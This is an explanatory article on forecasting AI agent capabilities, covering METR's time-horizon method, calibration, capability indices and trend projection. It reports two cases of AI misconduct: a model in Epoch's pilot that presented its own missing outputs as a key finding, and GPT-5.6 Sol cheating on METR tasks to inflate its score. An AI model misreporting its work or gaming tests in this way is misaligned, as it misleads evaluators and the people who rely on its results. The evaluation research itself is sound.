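# Forecasting AI agent capabilities and planning without relying on one forecast

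## What is being forecast, and how a plan comes to depend on it

AI capability forecasting means estimating what AI systems will be able to do, and when. Governments use these estimates to decide how soon to write rules or train inspectors. Companies use them to decide what to build and whom to hire, and research groups use them to find problems that will still matter by the time they finish. Much of the current interest is in AI agents, whose abilities have grown fast and which take actions, while earlier systems mostly answered questions.

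An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of how engineers build such systems, describes a loop in which the agent takes in observations, tracks its progress, chooses an action, carries it out and adjusts to the result. For example, an agent repairing a faulty program opens the files, runs the tests, reads the error messages, changes a line and runs the tests again. A chatbot that returns one answer to one question has no such loop. Agency comes in degrees, so counting agents requires a cutoff. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed systems, includes only those that can do most tasks independently and can, in practice, write to a computer and choose their own tools.

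AI agents in late 2026 are strong but uneven, and their progress is clearest on tasks where a computer can check the answer. By May, the best agents succeeded about half the time on software tasks that would take a human expert roughly sixteen hours, according to *Math for AI safety* (2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that the abilities useful for AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026, an update from the testing nonprofit METR). METR also had models design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

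### Capability, score and effect

A capability is what a system can do across a range of conditions, including untested ones. People observe it only indirectly, through a score on a benchmark, which Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, define as a dataset paired with a scoring metric. An effect is a change in the world outside the test, such as hours saved, jobs lost or a network broken into. A forecaster can be right about the capability, the score or the effect and wrong about the other two.

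Benchmark scores are weaker evidence of capability than the benchmarks' names suggest. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how each benchmark ranked the models. If a reasoning benchmark measures reasoning, its ranking should agree more closely with those of other reasoning benchmarks than with those of knowledge benchmarks. The rankings often did not follow this pattern. For example, a widely used test of social bias ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like the other bias tests. The study left out tasks with more than one turn, so it bears on agents only indirectly, but agent benchmarks are more complex and there is little reason to expect them to measure capabilities more accurately. *One Capability or Many* (2026) cites a 2025 review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues, which found that only 53.4% offered any evidence of measuring what they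 were meant to measure. Scores also depend on the test conditions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) lists the wording of the prompt, the scaffold (the software around a model that gives it tools and memory) and the amount of computing power, all of which often differ from those in a real product.

There is a second gap between capability and effect. The research group Epoch AI gave leading models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the output by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average but still failed, because a manager would have rejected or sent back their work on every task. In one pilot experiment, a model set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then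 presented the missing answers as a key finding. After newer models came out in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard, including the two that ranked highest on Epoch's own capability index.

These are one organisation's tasks, judged by a strict pass mark, and a flawed draft can still save someone an afternoon. But the pass mark matters for timing. Epoch dropped one task, making basic charts, because a model had become good enough at it, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Scores may rise slowly for years with little effect, and the effect may then arrive one task at a time, as models become good enough at each task that people stop checking their work.

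Institutions also delay the effects of a new capability. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that software developers took up coding assistants widely within one to four years of release, whereas medical AI that matches doctors in research settings often needs another three to five years for approval, integration and training. A single capability therefore takes effect at different times in different fields. Test scores, capabilities and effects each need their own forecast. "Will the best score on this benchmark pass 90% by December 2027?" is about a test, "Will agents be able to run a month-long software project unsupervised?" is about capability, and "Will firms employ a tenth fewer junior programmers?" also depends on wages, law and habit.

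### What counts as a forecast

A forecast, in the strict sense, is a probability, or a range with probabilities, for a dated and checkable outcome. "Agents will soon do most office work" doesn't qualify because it has no probability or date and is too vague to check. When the unknown is a date, the forecast is a probability distribution over the years in which the event might happen.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, has published a probability distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay on planning under this kind of uncertainty, describes it. The most likely year is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance that AI will have reached that level by then. His median, the year by which he thinks AI is as likely as not to have done so, is 2030. His 80% interval, which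 leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Because the distribution has a long right tail, its median is later than its peak, and neither year describes it well.

One test of a forecaster who gives probabilities is calibration, the match between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 80%, about 80% occur. A common measure of the quality of probability forecasts is the Brier score, which Brier (1950), of the United States Weather Bureau, proposed in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. For each possible outcome, it squares the difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 if that outcome occurred, 0 if not). A forecast's score is the sum of these squares, and a forecaster's score is the average over all their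 forecasts. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Many later users count only one side of a yes-or-no question, which halves the score.

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that some agent will pass a certain test this year. If one does, the forecaster's Brier score is (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08. If none does, it is (0.8 − 0)² + (0.2 − 1)² = 1.28. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes the 80% should expect a score of 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 1.28 = 0.32. Claiming certainty would raise the expected score to 0.2 × 2 = 0.40, and saying 50% would raise it to 0.50. Brier remarked that a forecaster who writes down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". He chose this formula because forecasters get the lowest expected score by stating the probability they believe.

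In a series of 85 rain forecasts from Brier's records, the forecaster was poorly calibrated. It rained only half the time when the forecaster had put the chance of rain at 80% or more. Good calibration alone is not enough, though. In ten other forecasts, it rained three times, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.42. The actual forecaster, who told wet periods from dry ones, scored 0.19, where lower is better.

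The Weather Bureau could check its experimental forecasts every six hours. Someone who forecasts the arrival of AI that outdoes every expert gets one result, perhaps decades later, and a single result can hardly refute a 27% chance. People can therefore measure calibration in this field on short-range questions, but must assume it holds for the long-range ones that matter most to a plan.

### Forecasts, scenarios and assumptions

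Planners use scenarios, which are coherent accounts of possible futures, to test a plan. The OECD drew up four for the state of AI in 2030, which Bengio and colleagues reproduce. In the first, progress stalls, and AI systems do tasks that take hours with a lot of human help. In the second, progress slows, and the systems are useful assistants. In the third, progress continues, and they are expert collaborators that can handle a month's work. In the fourth, progress accelerates until they match human remote workers. Bengio and colleagues call all four plausible and do not say which is most likely.

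Adding detail to a scenario makes it more useful as a test but less likely to come true as written, because every added event also has to happen. Readers easily miss this. *AI 2027* described AI research automating itself within a few years, but by the time it was being written, co-author Kokotajlo's median forecast had already moved past 2027. Forethought observes that many news outlets nonetheless reported it as a sharp prediction, and expects people to call the authors discredited when 2027 passes without the events described.

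An assumption is a statement that planners treat as true while they write the rest of the plan, for example that staff will be able to review every change an agent makes, or that the best models will stay too expensive for small-time criminals. It has no probability attached, and often nobody has written it down. The sentence "agents can do a month's work by 2030" can serve as any of the three. It is a forecast when someone gives it a probability, part of a scenario when a ministry tests its budget against a story that includes it, and an assumption when the budget works only if the sentence is true.

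### When the parties cannot agree on the odds

The DMDU Society, an association of specialists in decision-making under deep uncertainty, defines such uncertainty as a situation in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the model that links actions to consequences, the probabilities to put into it, or which consequences matter and how much. Two insurers who disagree about whether a particular house will burn down are not in this situation, because they can consult the same fire statistics.

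Analysts have long disagreed about whether this calls for special methods. The short guide *Deep Uncertainty* explains that many analysts consider subjective probabilities sufficient in every case, with careful checks on how much the answer depends on them. Others, drawing on Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), reply that in some situations nobody can define the probabilities. One reader of the online essay *model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty* defended the first view by arguing that a person who can do no better than assign equal odds to every outcome already has a distribution and can calculate with it.

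But equal odds depend on how the outcomes are divided. If each of the OECD's four scenarios gets 25%, there is an even chance that progress continues or accelerates. If "stalls" and "slows" are merged and the three remaining scenarios get equal odds, that chance rises to two in three, though nobody has learned anything about AI. Planners who refuse to use probabilities have the same problem, because a plan's average performance across a set of scenarios depends on which scenarios are in the set. Lecture notes also called *Deep Uncertainty* point out that choosing the set amounts to choosing a distribution; leaving out the fast scenario in effect gives it a probability of zero.

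AI progress partly fits the definition, and fits it better the further ahead one looks. Informed people disagree about the mechanism, above all about how much AI systems will speed up AI research. Bengio and colleagues describe a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that, within the next few years, AI would advance as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20%, and generalists with strong forecasting records gave 8%. Forecasts of when AI will reach particular capabilities differ even more. Forethought contrasts the views of Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI. In early 2025, Amodei expected AI with the abilities of a "country of geniuses" almost certainly by 2030. Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work is 2045. Part of the difficulty is that they are not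 forecasting quite the same event.

Yet the experts state probabilities, and these overlap. When Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra each drew a distribution in 2023 for the automation of nearly all remote jobs, the three curves had the same lopsided shape but were stretched by different amounts. Forethought suggests that blending them would be a reasonable choice for a planner. Ordinary probability works well for a benchmark score six months away, because forecasters share the data and know when they will learn the answer. They have no shared model or record of past success for predicting how agents will affect employment in 2035. A numerical estimate is still useful there as a summary of opinion, but a planner should expect it to be revised.

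### How a median becomes a date

Budgets and contracts need dates. Suppose a labour ministry wants retraining centres open before AI matches the best human experts. Its analyst includes Kokotajlo's whole distribution in a long memorandum, but the two-page summary for the minister gives only "around 2030, with wide uncertainty". The minister's office decides to open the centres at the end of 2029. The procurement team, which has seen only that date, schedules a lease and a syllabus for 2028 to meet it. Everyone has acted sensibly, but the plan now assumes 2030, which was only the middle of a distribution. Anchoring, the pull of a first number on later estimates, will help keep that date in place.

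Forethought breaks the same distribution down by American presidential term, putting 28% on the term that ends in January 2029, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after that and 24% on everything later. The ministry's plan covers only the second of these terms, which leaves out 65% of the distribution. In *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, Brown quotes the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who judged that passing on forecasts without their uncertainty generally brings "the largest possible reduction in quality and value".

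The ministry has also treated Kokotajlo's forecast of a capability as a forecast of job losses, which the centres exist to deal with. Job losses could follow the capability by years in hospitals and by months in software firms.

Two errors are possible: preparing too late and spending on the wrong thing. In the 28% case, the need may arise while the builders are still at work, and extra money in 2028 will not produce trained teachers in a month. In the 37% of cases that fall after January 2033, the centres stand ready for years with a syllabus designed for the agents of 2028, while the leading companies, the technology and the government may all have changed. Bengio and colleagues describe similar pitfalls for policymakers, who can underestimate capabilities that emerge fast or overreact to advances that may never turn into practical use. Moving the opening date reduces one risk but increases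 the other, so the choice of date depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

Forethought argues against two tempting responses to a wide range of forecasts. One is for a minister to settle on whichever date in the range is most convenient. This is like a mayor who learns that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as usual because the experts also find it credible that it won't. The other is for the ministry to wait until the experts agree. They will probably agree only when the event is imminent, and by then the ministry can do little except react.

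## Measuring what AI agents can do

Any date in a plan like the ministry's starts from an estimate of what agents can do now. The most widely quoted estimate is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human expert working time, at which an agent has a stated chance of success, usually 50%. METR introduced the measure in March 2025 and has since plotted it for major models against their release dates. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that the *New York Times* compared the chart to Moore's law and that the chart helped prompt calls to slow AI development. Much of its appeal lies in the unit, because most people can picture a job that takes an expert two hours more easily than they can interpret a benchmark score of 62%.

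### The time-horizon method

METR begins with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The January 2026 version has 228 of them, in 79 families of related tasks, and the longest would take a person about 30 hours. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result.

The next step is to time people on the tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the testers are professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents and work as fast as they can. About four people attempt each task. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which reduces the effect of one very slow tester. If three people need one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of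 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours, while the ordinary average is two hours and twenty minutes. METR has no valid measurement for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's estimate for those.

METR's staff then choose a scaffold for the new model and use a small practice set to find and fix obvious faults. On the main set, the agent makes six independent attempts at each task, within limits on time and on the amount of text it can process. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating and correct the scores. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

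For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = α − β log₂ t

Here t is the time a person needs, in minutes, and p is the agent's chance of success on a task of that length. The odds of success are p / (1 − p), and the logarithm on the left is natural. A higher α means a stronger agent, and β sets how much the odds fall each time the task doubles in length. METR's software finds the α and β that make the recorded successes and failures most probable. It gives less weight to each task from a large family, because an agent that fails one task in a family will often fail the others too.

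The curve determines both horizons. At a 50% chance of success, the odds are 1 and their natural logarithm is 0, so log₂ t = α/β and the horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80%, the odds are 4 to 1 and their natural logarithm is 1.39, so log₂ t = (α − 1.39)/β.

Suppose an agent's results give α = 4.16 and β = 0.693. Its 50% horizon is 2^6, or 64 minutes, and its 80% horizon is 2^4, or 16 minutes. With this β, the odds of success halve whenever the task doubles in length. They are 2 to 1 for a 32-minute task (a 67% chance), 1 to 1 for a 64-minute task (50%), and 1 to 2 for a 128-minute task (33%).

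METR estimates the doubling time by plotting the horizons of the best models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fitting a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the release dates are not used to estimate the horizons themselves. The exponential growth is therefore a pattern in the data, not a result of the logistic formula.

### What a time horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon describes how long a task takes people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. In a January note, a leading contributor to the original study corrected the misreading of horizons as agent working time and added that many people overstate how precise the measurements are (METR, 2026).

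An agent with a two-hour horizon can succeed consistently at some two-hour tasks and fail consistently at others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data. All of an agent's attempts at a task had the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% expected from the curve if attempts were independent. Trying again is therefore a less effective way to make up for unreliability than it would be if attempts were independent. Six independent attempts with even odds would produce at least one success 98% of the time, but repeated attempts don't help when the agent cannot do the task.

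Whether a 50% success rate is good enough depends on who checks the work. *Misplaced panic over AI progress* contrasts a research team, which can run the agent, keep the good results and throw away the rest, with a company that sends the output straight to customers and needs a success rate of somewhere between 95% and 99.9%. The agent in the example above, with its 64-minute horizon at 50%, would have a horizon of about three and a half minutes at 95% and 39 seconds at 99%, if the curve held that far. METR does not publish 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects 99% horizons to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, which have moved closely together, but at that rate a horizon of 39 seconds would still take a long time to grow to cover long tasks.

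METR's human testers start each task without prior context, so its two-hour tasks are closer to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours than to what an experienced employee could do on a familiar project. The tasks are also tidier than most paid work, which involves other people and goals that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls the tasks contrived and the human testers a small, biased sample of METR's peers. It says METR has been open about the first problem but less so about the second.

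The method sometimes fails outside software. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels, but on video-understanding tasks, the time a task takes humans barely predicted whether an AI succeeded. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found a similarly weak relationship across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Where human time does not predict success, the fitted curve is nearly flat, so the point where it crosses 50% means little.

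METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, even though they would take one person a thousand hours, because a thousand people could each solve one. An example of a long task in METR's sense is debugging a complex system where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

### The revision of January 2026

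The first suite had 170 tasks, drawn from a set of single-step computer operations, a larger set of software tasks and a small set of AI research problems. On these, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the suite was becoming too easy by the end of 2025, since most of its tasks took people eight hours or less. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes a revised suite with 73 new tasks. METR removed 15 of the original tasks and changed another 53, mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was faulty or the task was easy to cheat on. It also moved the tests to new software.

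| | March 2025 suite | January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The match in the doubling time since 2019 offers limited reassurance, because METR carried over the oldest models' earlier results instead of retesting them. The later periods give a fairer comparison. The new tasks lowered the horizons of old models and raised those of recent ones. The horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. This made the trend steeper and shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, although no AI system had improved in the meantime. METR thinks the new tasks probably have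 a slightly different spread of difficulty, so that the two suites measure slightly different things.

Changing the software mattered less. When METR ran the original tasks on both the old and the new software, the time horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164, and that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78. Both shifts are within the wide margins of error.

METR estimates the margins by bootstrapping. It draws many random samples from its task families, tasks and runs, refits the curve to each, and records how much the horizon varies. For Claude Opus 4.5, the old suite gave a horizon of 4.8 hours, with a 95% interval from under 2 to 21 hours. The new suite gave 5.3 hours, with an interval of 2.8 to 12 hours. The estimate became more precise, but the gain came from long tasks, and METR had estimated most of their human times. Bootstrapping takes each human time as given, so the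 interval does not include errors in those estimates.

### Running out of hard tasks

A benchmark is saturated when systems solve nearly all of its tasks, so it no longer separates the strong ones. For a time horizon, which is the task length at which an agent's success curve crosses 50%, saturation first shows up as a wider margin of error. If an agent completes nearly every task of up to eight hours, its time horizon depends on the few longer tasks, and one more success or failure can move it by hours.

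Within weeks of the revision, METR tested Claude Opus 4.6 and estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, called the benchmark nearly saturated in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and did not take the figure literally. But she reported that, of 19 software engineering tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Agents had also written web browsers and compilers, which would take one person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than a simple reading of the agents' time horizons would have suggested.

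On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. By then, the best agents had reached roughly that length. METR added no more models to that version of the chart.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exposed a different weakness. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold, where cheating means improving the score by breaking the rules of the test instead of solving the task. The estimate then depended on how METR scored those attempts:

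- When METR followed its usual practice and counted them as failures, the horizon was about 11 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40.
- When it discarded them, the horizon was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. The upper limit is more than five years of full-time work.
- When it counted them as successes, the horizon was over 270 hours.

None of these scoring rules gives METR the measurement it wanted, because cheating on a task doesn't show whether the agent could have solved it honestly. Counting the attempt as a failure risks setting the horizon too low, and counting it as a success sets it too high. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most.

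METR called none of the three numbers robust. It still judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. This was a sensible way to judge safety, but because it relied partly on the trend, the result cannot also count as new evidence for that trend.

### The update of November 2026

On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next version, which adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Citing the news outlet The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

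The 3.6-month doubling time is about 110 days, which lies between the January suite's figures for the periods since 2023 (131 days) and since 2024 (89 days), so on its own it is not evidence that progress has sped up. METR also reported in January that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, which is a doubling every three and a half months. At this rate, growing from 16 hours to a 40-hour week takes 1.3 doublings, or just under five months, so the new level roughly fits METR's May measurement. The comparison is loose because the tasks changed in between. The seven-month doubling time that some people still quote describes the whole period since 2019 and is out of date as a guide to the recent pace.

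The open-ended tasks matter because the original ones all had answers that a program could check. Companies train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. This works best where a computer can do the scoring, as in programming and mathematics. Tasks that a program can check are therefore convenient for both benchmarks and training, so a suite made only of them will tend to show agents at their best. Choosing a new research direction, by contrast, is very hard to score, since it may take years to find out whether the choice was good.

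Models did worse than people on tasks that called for judgement. According to Newsroom America, they designed no test that METR's staff found useful, and they were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Accounts of the most recent models differ. Faisal writes that no model cleared METR's bar on judgement-heavy work, but Newsroom America quotes METR as placing newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR's own words deserve more weight than Faisal's summary, and they are compatible with the staff's verdict if a test can be passable without being useful to METR. If METR's description is right, agents are improving at this kind of work too, from a lower starting point.

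It is much harder to say how fast AI agents are improving on tasks that experts must grade. A verdict such as "borderline" has no natural unit, so researchers can't calculate a doubling time from it, and an expert has to spend time on every grade. Matt Putz, a researcher at METR, expects that it will stay difficult to establish trends on hard-to-check tasks. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move towards more creative tests but said that a fuller understanding will need much more work.

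### Errors in the human times

METR treats its estimate of how long a human takes on each task as exact, even when it rests on a few attempts or somebody's guess. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for errors in these times, which made the margins of error 14% wider. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. An increase makes sense because people who gave up would probably have needed longer than those who finished, so leaving them out makes a task look shorter than it is. If METR's testers were consistently faster or slower than typical experts, by as much as individual testers differ from one another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of about 2.3.

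The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version. If three successive models have horizons of one, two and four hours, and typical experts are really 2.3 times slower than METR's testers, the corrected horizons are 2.3, 4.6 and 9.2 hours. Each is still twice the previous one, so the doubling time does not change. This partly answers Transformer's complaint about the sample of testers. An unrepresentative group can greatly distort the level of the horizon without affecting its growth rate, as long as the group is equally unrepresentative on short and long tasks.

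That condition may not hold. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest testers, the long tasks would look too short relative to the short ones, and the true horizon would be growing faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler needed more data to check this and asked METR for it. The robustness check also doesn't cover the choice of tasks. In January, a change of tasks changed the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. The growth rate is the most dependable part of METR's results, but its uncertainty is larger than 10%.

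### Is every doubling equally hard?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a human takes makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced log₂ t in the formula with a spline, a smooth, flexible curve. They fitted its shape to the data and required that it never fall.

The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between two and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes three. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

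To estimate each task's difficulty separately from its length, they used item-response theory, a set of statistical methods that examiners use to estimate students' ability and questions' difficulty together. A question counts as hard if only the best students get it right, and answering hard questions correctly raises a student's estimated ability. In this case, the AI systems are the students and the tasks are the questions. The time a person needs for a task helps predict its difficulty, but the task can be easier or harder than its length suggests.

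A more flexible curve will always fit the data it was fitted to better, so Nguyen and Fithian tested their methods on tasks they had held back. They split the task families into five groups, fitted the curves to four and predicted the results on the fifth, then repeated this for each group. Both of their new methods beat the straight-line version on all 12 measures, including versions of the Brier score. Much of the gain came from systems with horizons between two and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's original 95% intervals.

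Today's best agents have horizons of many hours, so the correction mainly affects the history of the trend and matters only indirectly for the future. Tasks of 100 or 1,000 hours may not follow the straight line, and a suite of longer tasks could have flat or steep stretches of its own. A small gain in ability on a flat stretch would make the horizon rise sharply and look like a breakthrough, whereas on a steep stretch the horizon would stall even if agents kept improving at the same rate.

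The reanalysis also supports METR's chart. Item-response theory gives each AI system an ability score that does not depend on converting difficulty into hours. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled these scores and found them almost identical to METR's horizons. They conclude that METR's straight-line method may be measuring ability well even where it gets the hours wrong. A planner can therefore trust what the chart shows about relative progress more than the statement that a given model handled nine-minute tasks.

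### Working out task length from model results

Timing experts on long tasks is slow and expensive, which is one reason why METR had measured times for only five of its 31 longest. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, propose to infer the human time from the performance of AI models. Their version of item-response theory gives the chance that a model succeeds at a task as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

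where θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty and a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half.

Liu and colleagues collected the successes and failures of many models on several benchmarks and used them to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. For the 170 tasks from METR's first suite with known human completion times, they plotted the logarithm of the time against the estimated difficulty. A straight line accounted for 81% of the variation. Human time increased by a factor of about 2.26 with each unit of difficulty, so the line predicts about five hours for a task two units harder than a one-hour task. This lets researchers estimate how long people would take on a new benchmark without timing anyone. The estimates agreed well with the rough human times that already existed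 for a set of real software repairs.

They also converted the abilities of successive leading models into time horizons and found a doubling time of about six months, which is close to METR's long-run figure and slower than its recent ones. They present this as independent confirmation of METR's trend, but it is only partly independent. The results on other benchmarks are new, but the conversion into hours uses METR's human times and shares their errors. The conversion also assumes a straight line, an assumption that Nguyen and Fithian found to fail between two and 30 minutes.

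BRIDGE can make measurement cheaper, but if no model can solve a task, the results show only that the task is hard, not how hard. Liu and colleagues therefore left out the tasks in one cybersecurity benchmark that no model had solved. Finding out whether such a task would take a person a week or a year still requires timing people or guessing.

### Capability indices

A capability index estimates a model's ability as a single number from its scores on many benchmarks. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI. Like BRIDGE, it uses item-response theory, but it applies the theory to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. Each benchmark has a difficulty, each model has an ability, and the gap between them determines the expected score.

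Simply averaging the scores would not work, as an invented example shows. Suppose that an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0, a hard one has a difficulty of 4, and both separate models equally sharply. The formula above (with a = 1) gives these scores:

| Model's ability | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 5% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 88% |

The second and third models would get almost the same score on the easy benchmark. On the hard one, a model of ability 1 and a much weaker one would both score close to zero. An average would also depend on which benchmarks each model was tested on. The index estimates ability from whatever scores exist, so it can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, provided that other models' scores link the benchmarks. When one benchmark saturates, Epoch can add a harder one and keep the same scale.

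The main advantages of an index over time horizons are that it needs no human timings, can cover many subjects and doesn't depend on one organisation's supply of long tasks. But, as Nguyen and Fithian note, an index is harder to interpret. Its zero point and unit size are arbitrary, as with temperature scales, so it can show that models improved more in one year than in the year before, but not that they became twice as capable. A gain of ten points also doesn't correspond to any particular piece of work.

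A single number also describes models well only if they differ mainly in overall ability rather than in what they are good at, and it becomes less informative the more unevenly they develop. A model that improved greatly at mathematics and not at all at judgement could rise on the index because the index contains more mathematics. Errors in the underlying benchmarks also carry over to the index, and a high rank does not guarantee usable work, as Hong found with Epoch's own tasks.

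Some analysts convert index scores into time horizons, which gives figures in hours even for models METR has not tested. The conversion assumes that the relationship between the two measures continues outside the range where both exist. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the resulting horizons are far longer than those OpenAI and Google report from their own work.

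## Projecting the measurements forward

A time horizon or an index score describes a model that already exists. To predict when future models will reach a given level, a forecaster has to assume something about future growth. The simplest assumption is that the recent rate will continue. Some other methods predict a model's general ability first and then its test scores. Others try to represent the causes of progress, including the work that AI systems now do on AI research.

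### Straight lines on a logarithmic scale

On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from one hour to two is as long as the step from ten hours to twenty. Anything that doubles at regular intervals therefore appears as a straight line. If the best time horizon is H₀ now and doubles every D months, then after t months it is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D)

Taking logarithms gives log₂ H(t) = log₂ H₀ + t/D, a line with slope 1/D. Forecasters fit this line to the horizons of past models and extend it. On this line, the horizon reaches a chosen length H₁ after time t = D × log₂(H₁/H₀).

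Claude Opus 4.5 came out in late November 2025 with a horizon of about five hours. Early in 2026, Cotra noted that the trend since 2019 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of December 2026, thirteen months after the release. The table compares this trend with two faster ones and gives the date at which each reaches 167 hours, about a month of full-time work.

| Doubling time | Basis | Doublings in 13 months | Horizon at end of 2026 | 167 hours reached |
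|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 months | METR's trend since 2019 | 2.0 | 20 hours | August 2028 |
| 4.3 months | METR's trend since 2023 | 3.0 | 41 hours | September 2027 |
| 3.6 months | Rate reported in November 2026 | 3.6 | 61 hours | June 2027 |

Every row has the same starting point, but the results differ threefold after thirteen months, and the dates for month-long tasks differ by up to fourteen months. A forecaster in 2025 could not have known the last rate. It shows only what a faster slope would have implied.

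The starting point is uncertain too. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 2.8 to 12 hours, and projecting it forward with a 4.3-month doubling time gives 23 to 98 hours. An error in the starting point shifts every later milestone by the same amount. If the true starting horizon is half the estimate, for example, each milestone arrives one doubling time late. The effect of an error in the doubling time grows the further ahead the milestone is, so it matters most for the long-range dates on which large investments depend.

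### Which years to fit

The doubling time depends heavily on which models the forecaster includes. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* gave about four months for models from 2024 and 2025, and three months for those from 2025 alone. The horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year if it doubles every seven months, and more than tenfold if it doubles every three and a half months.

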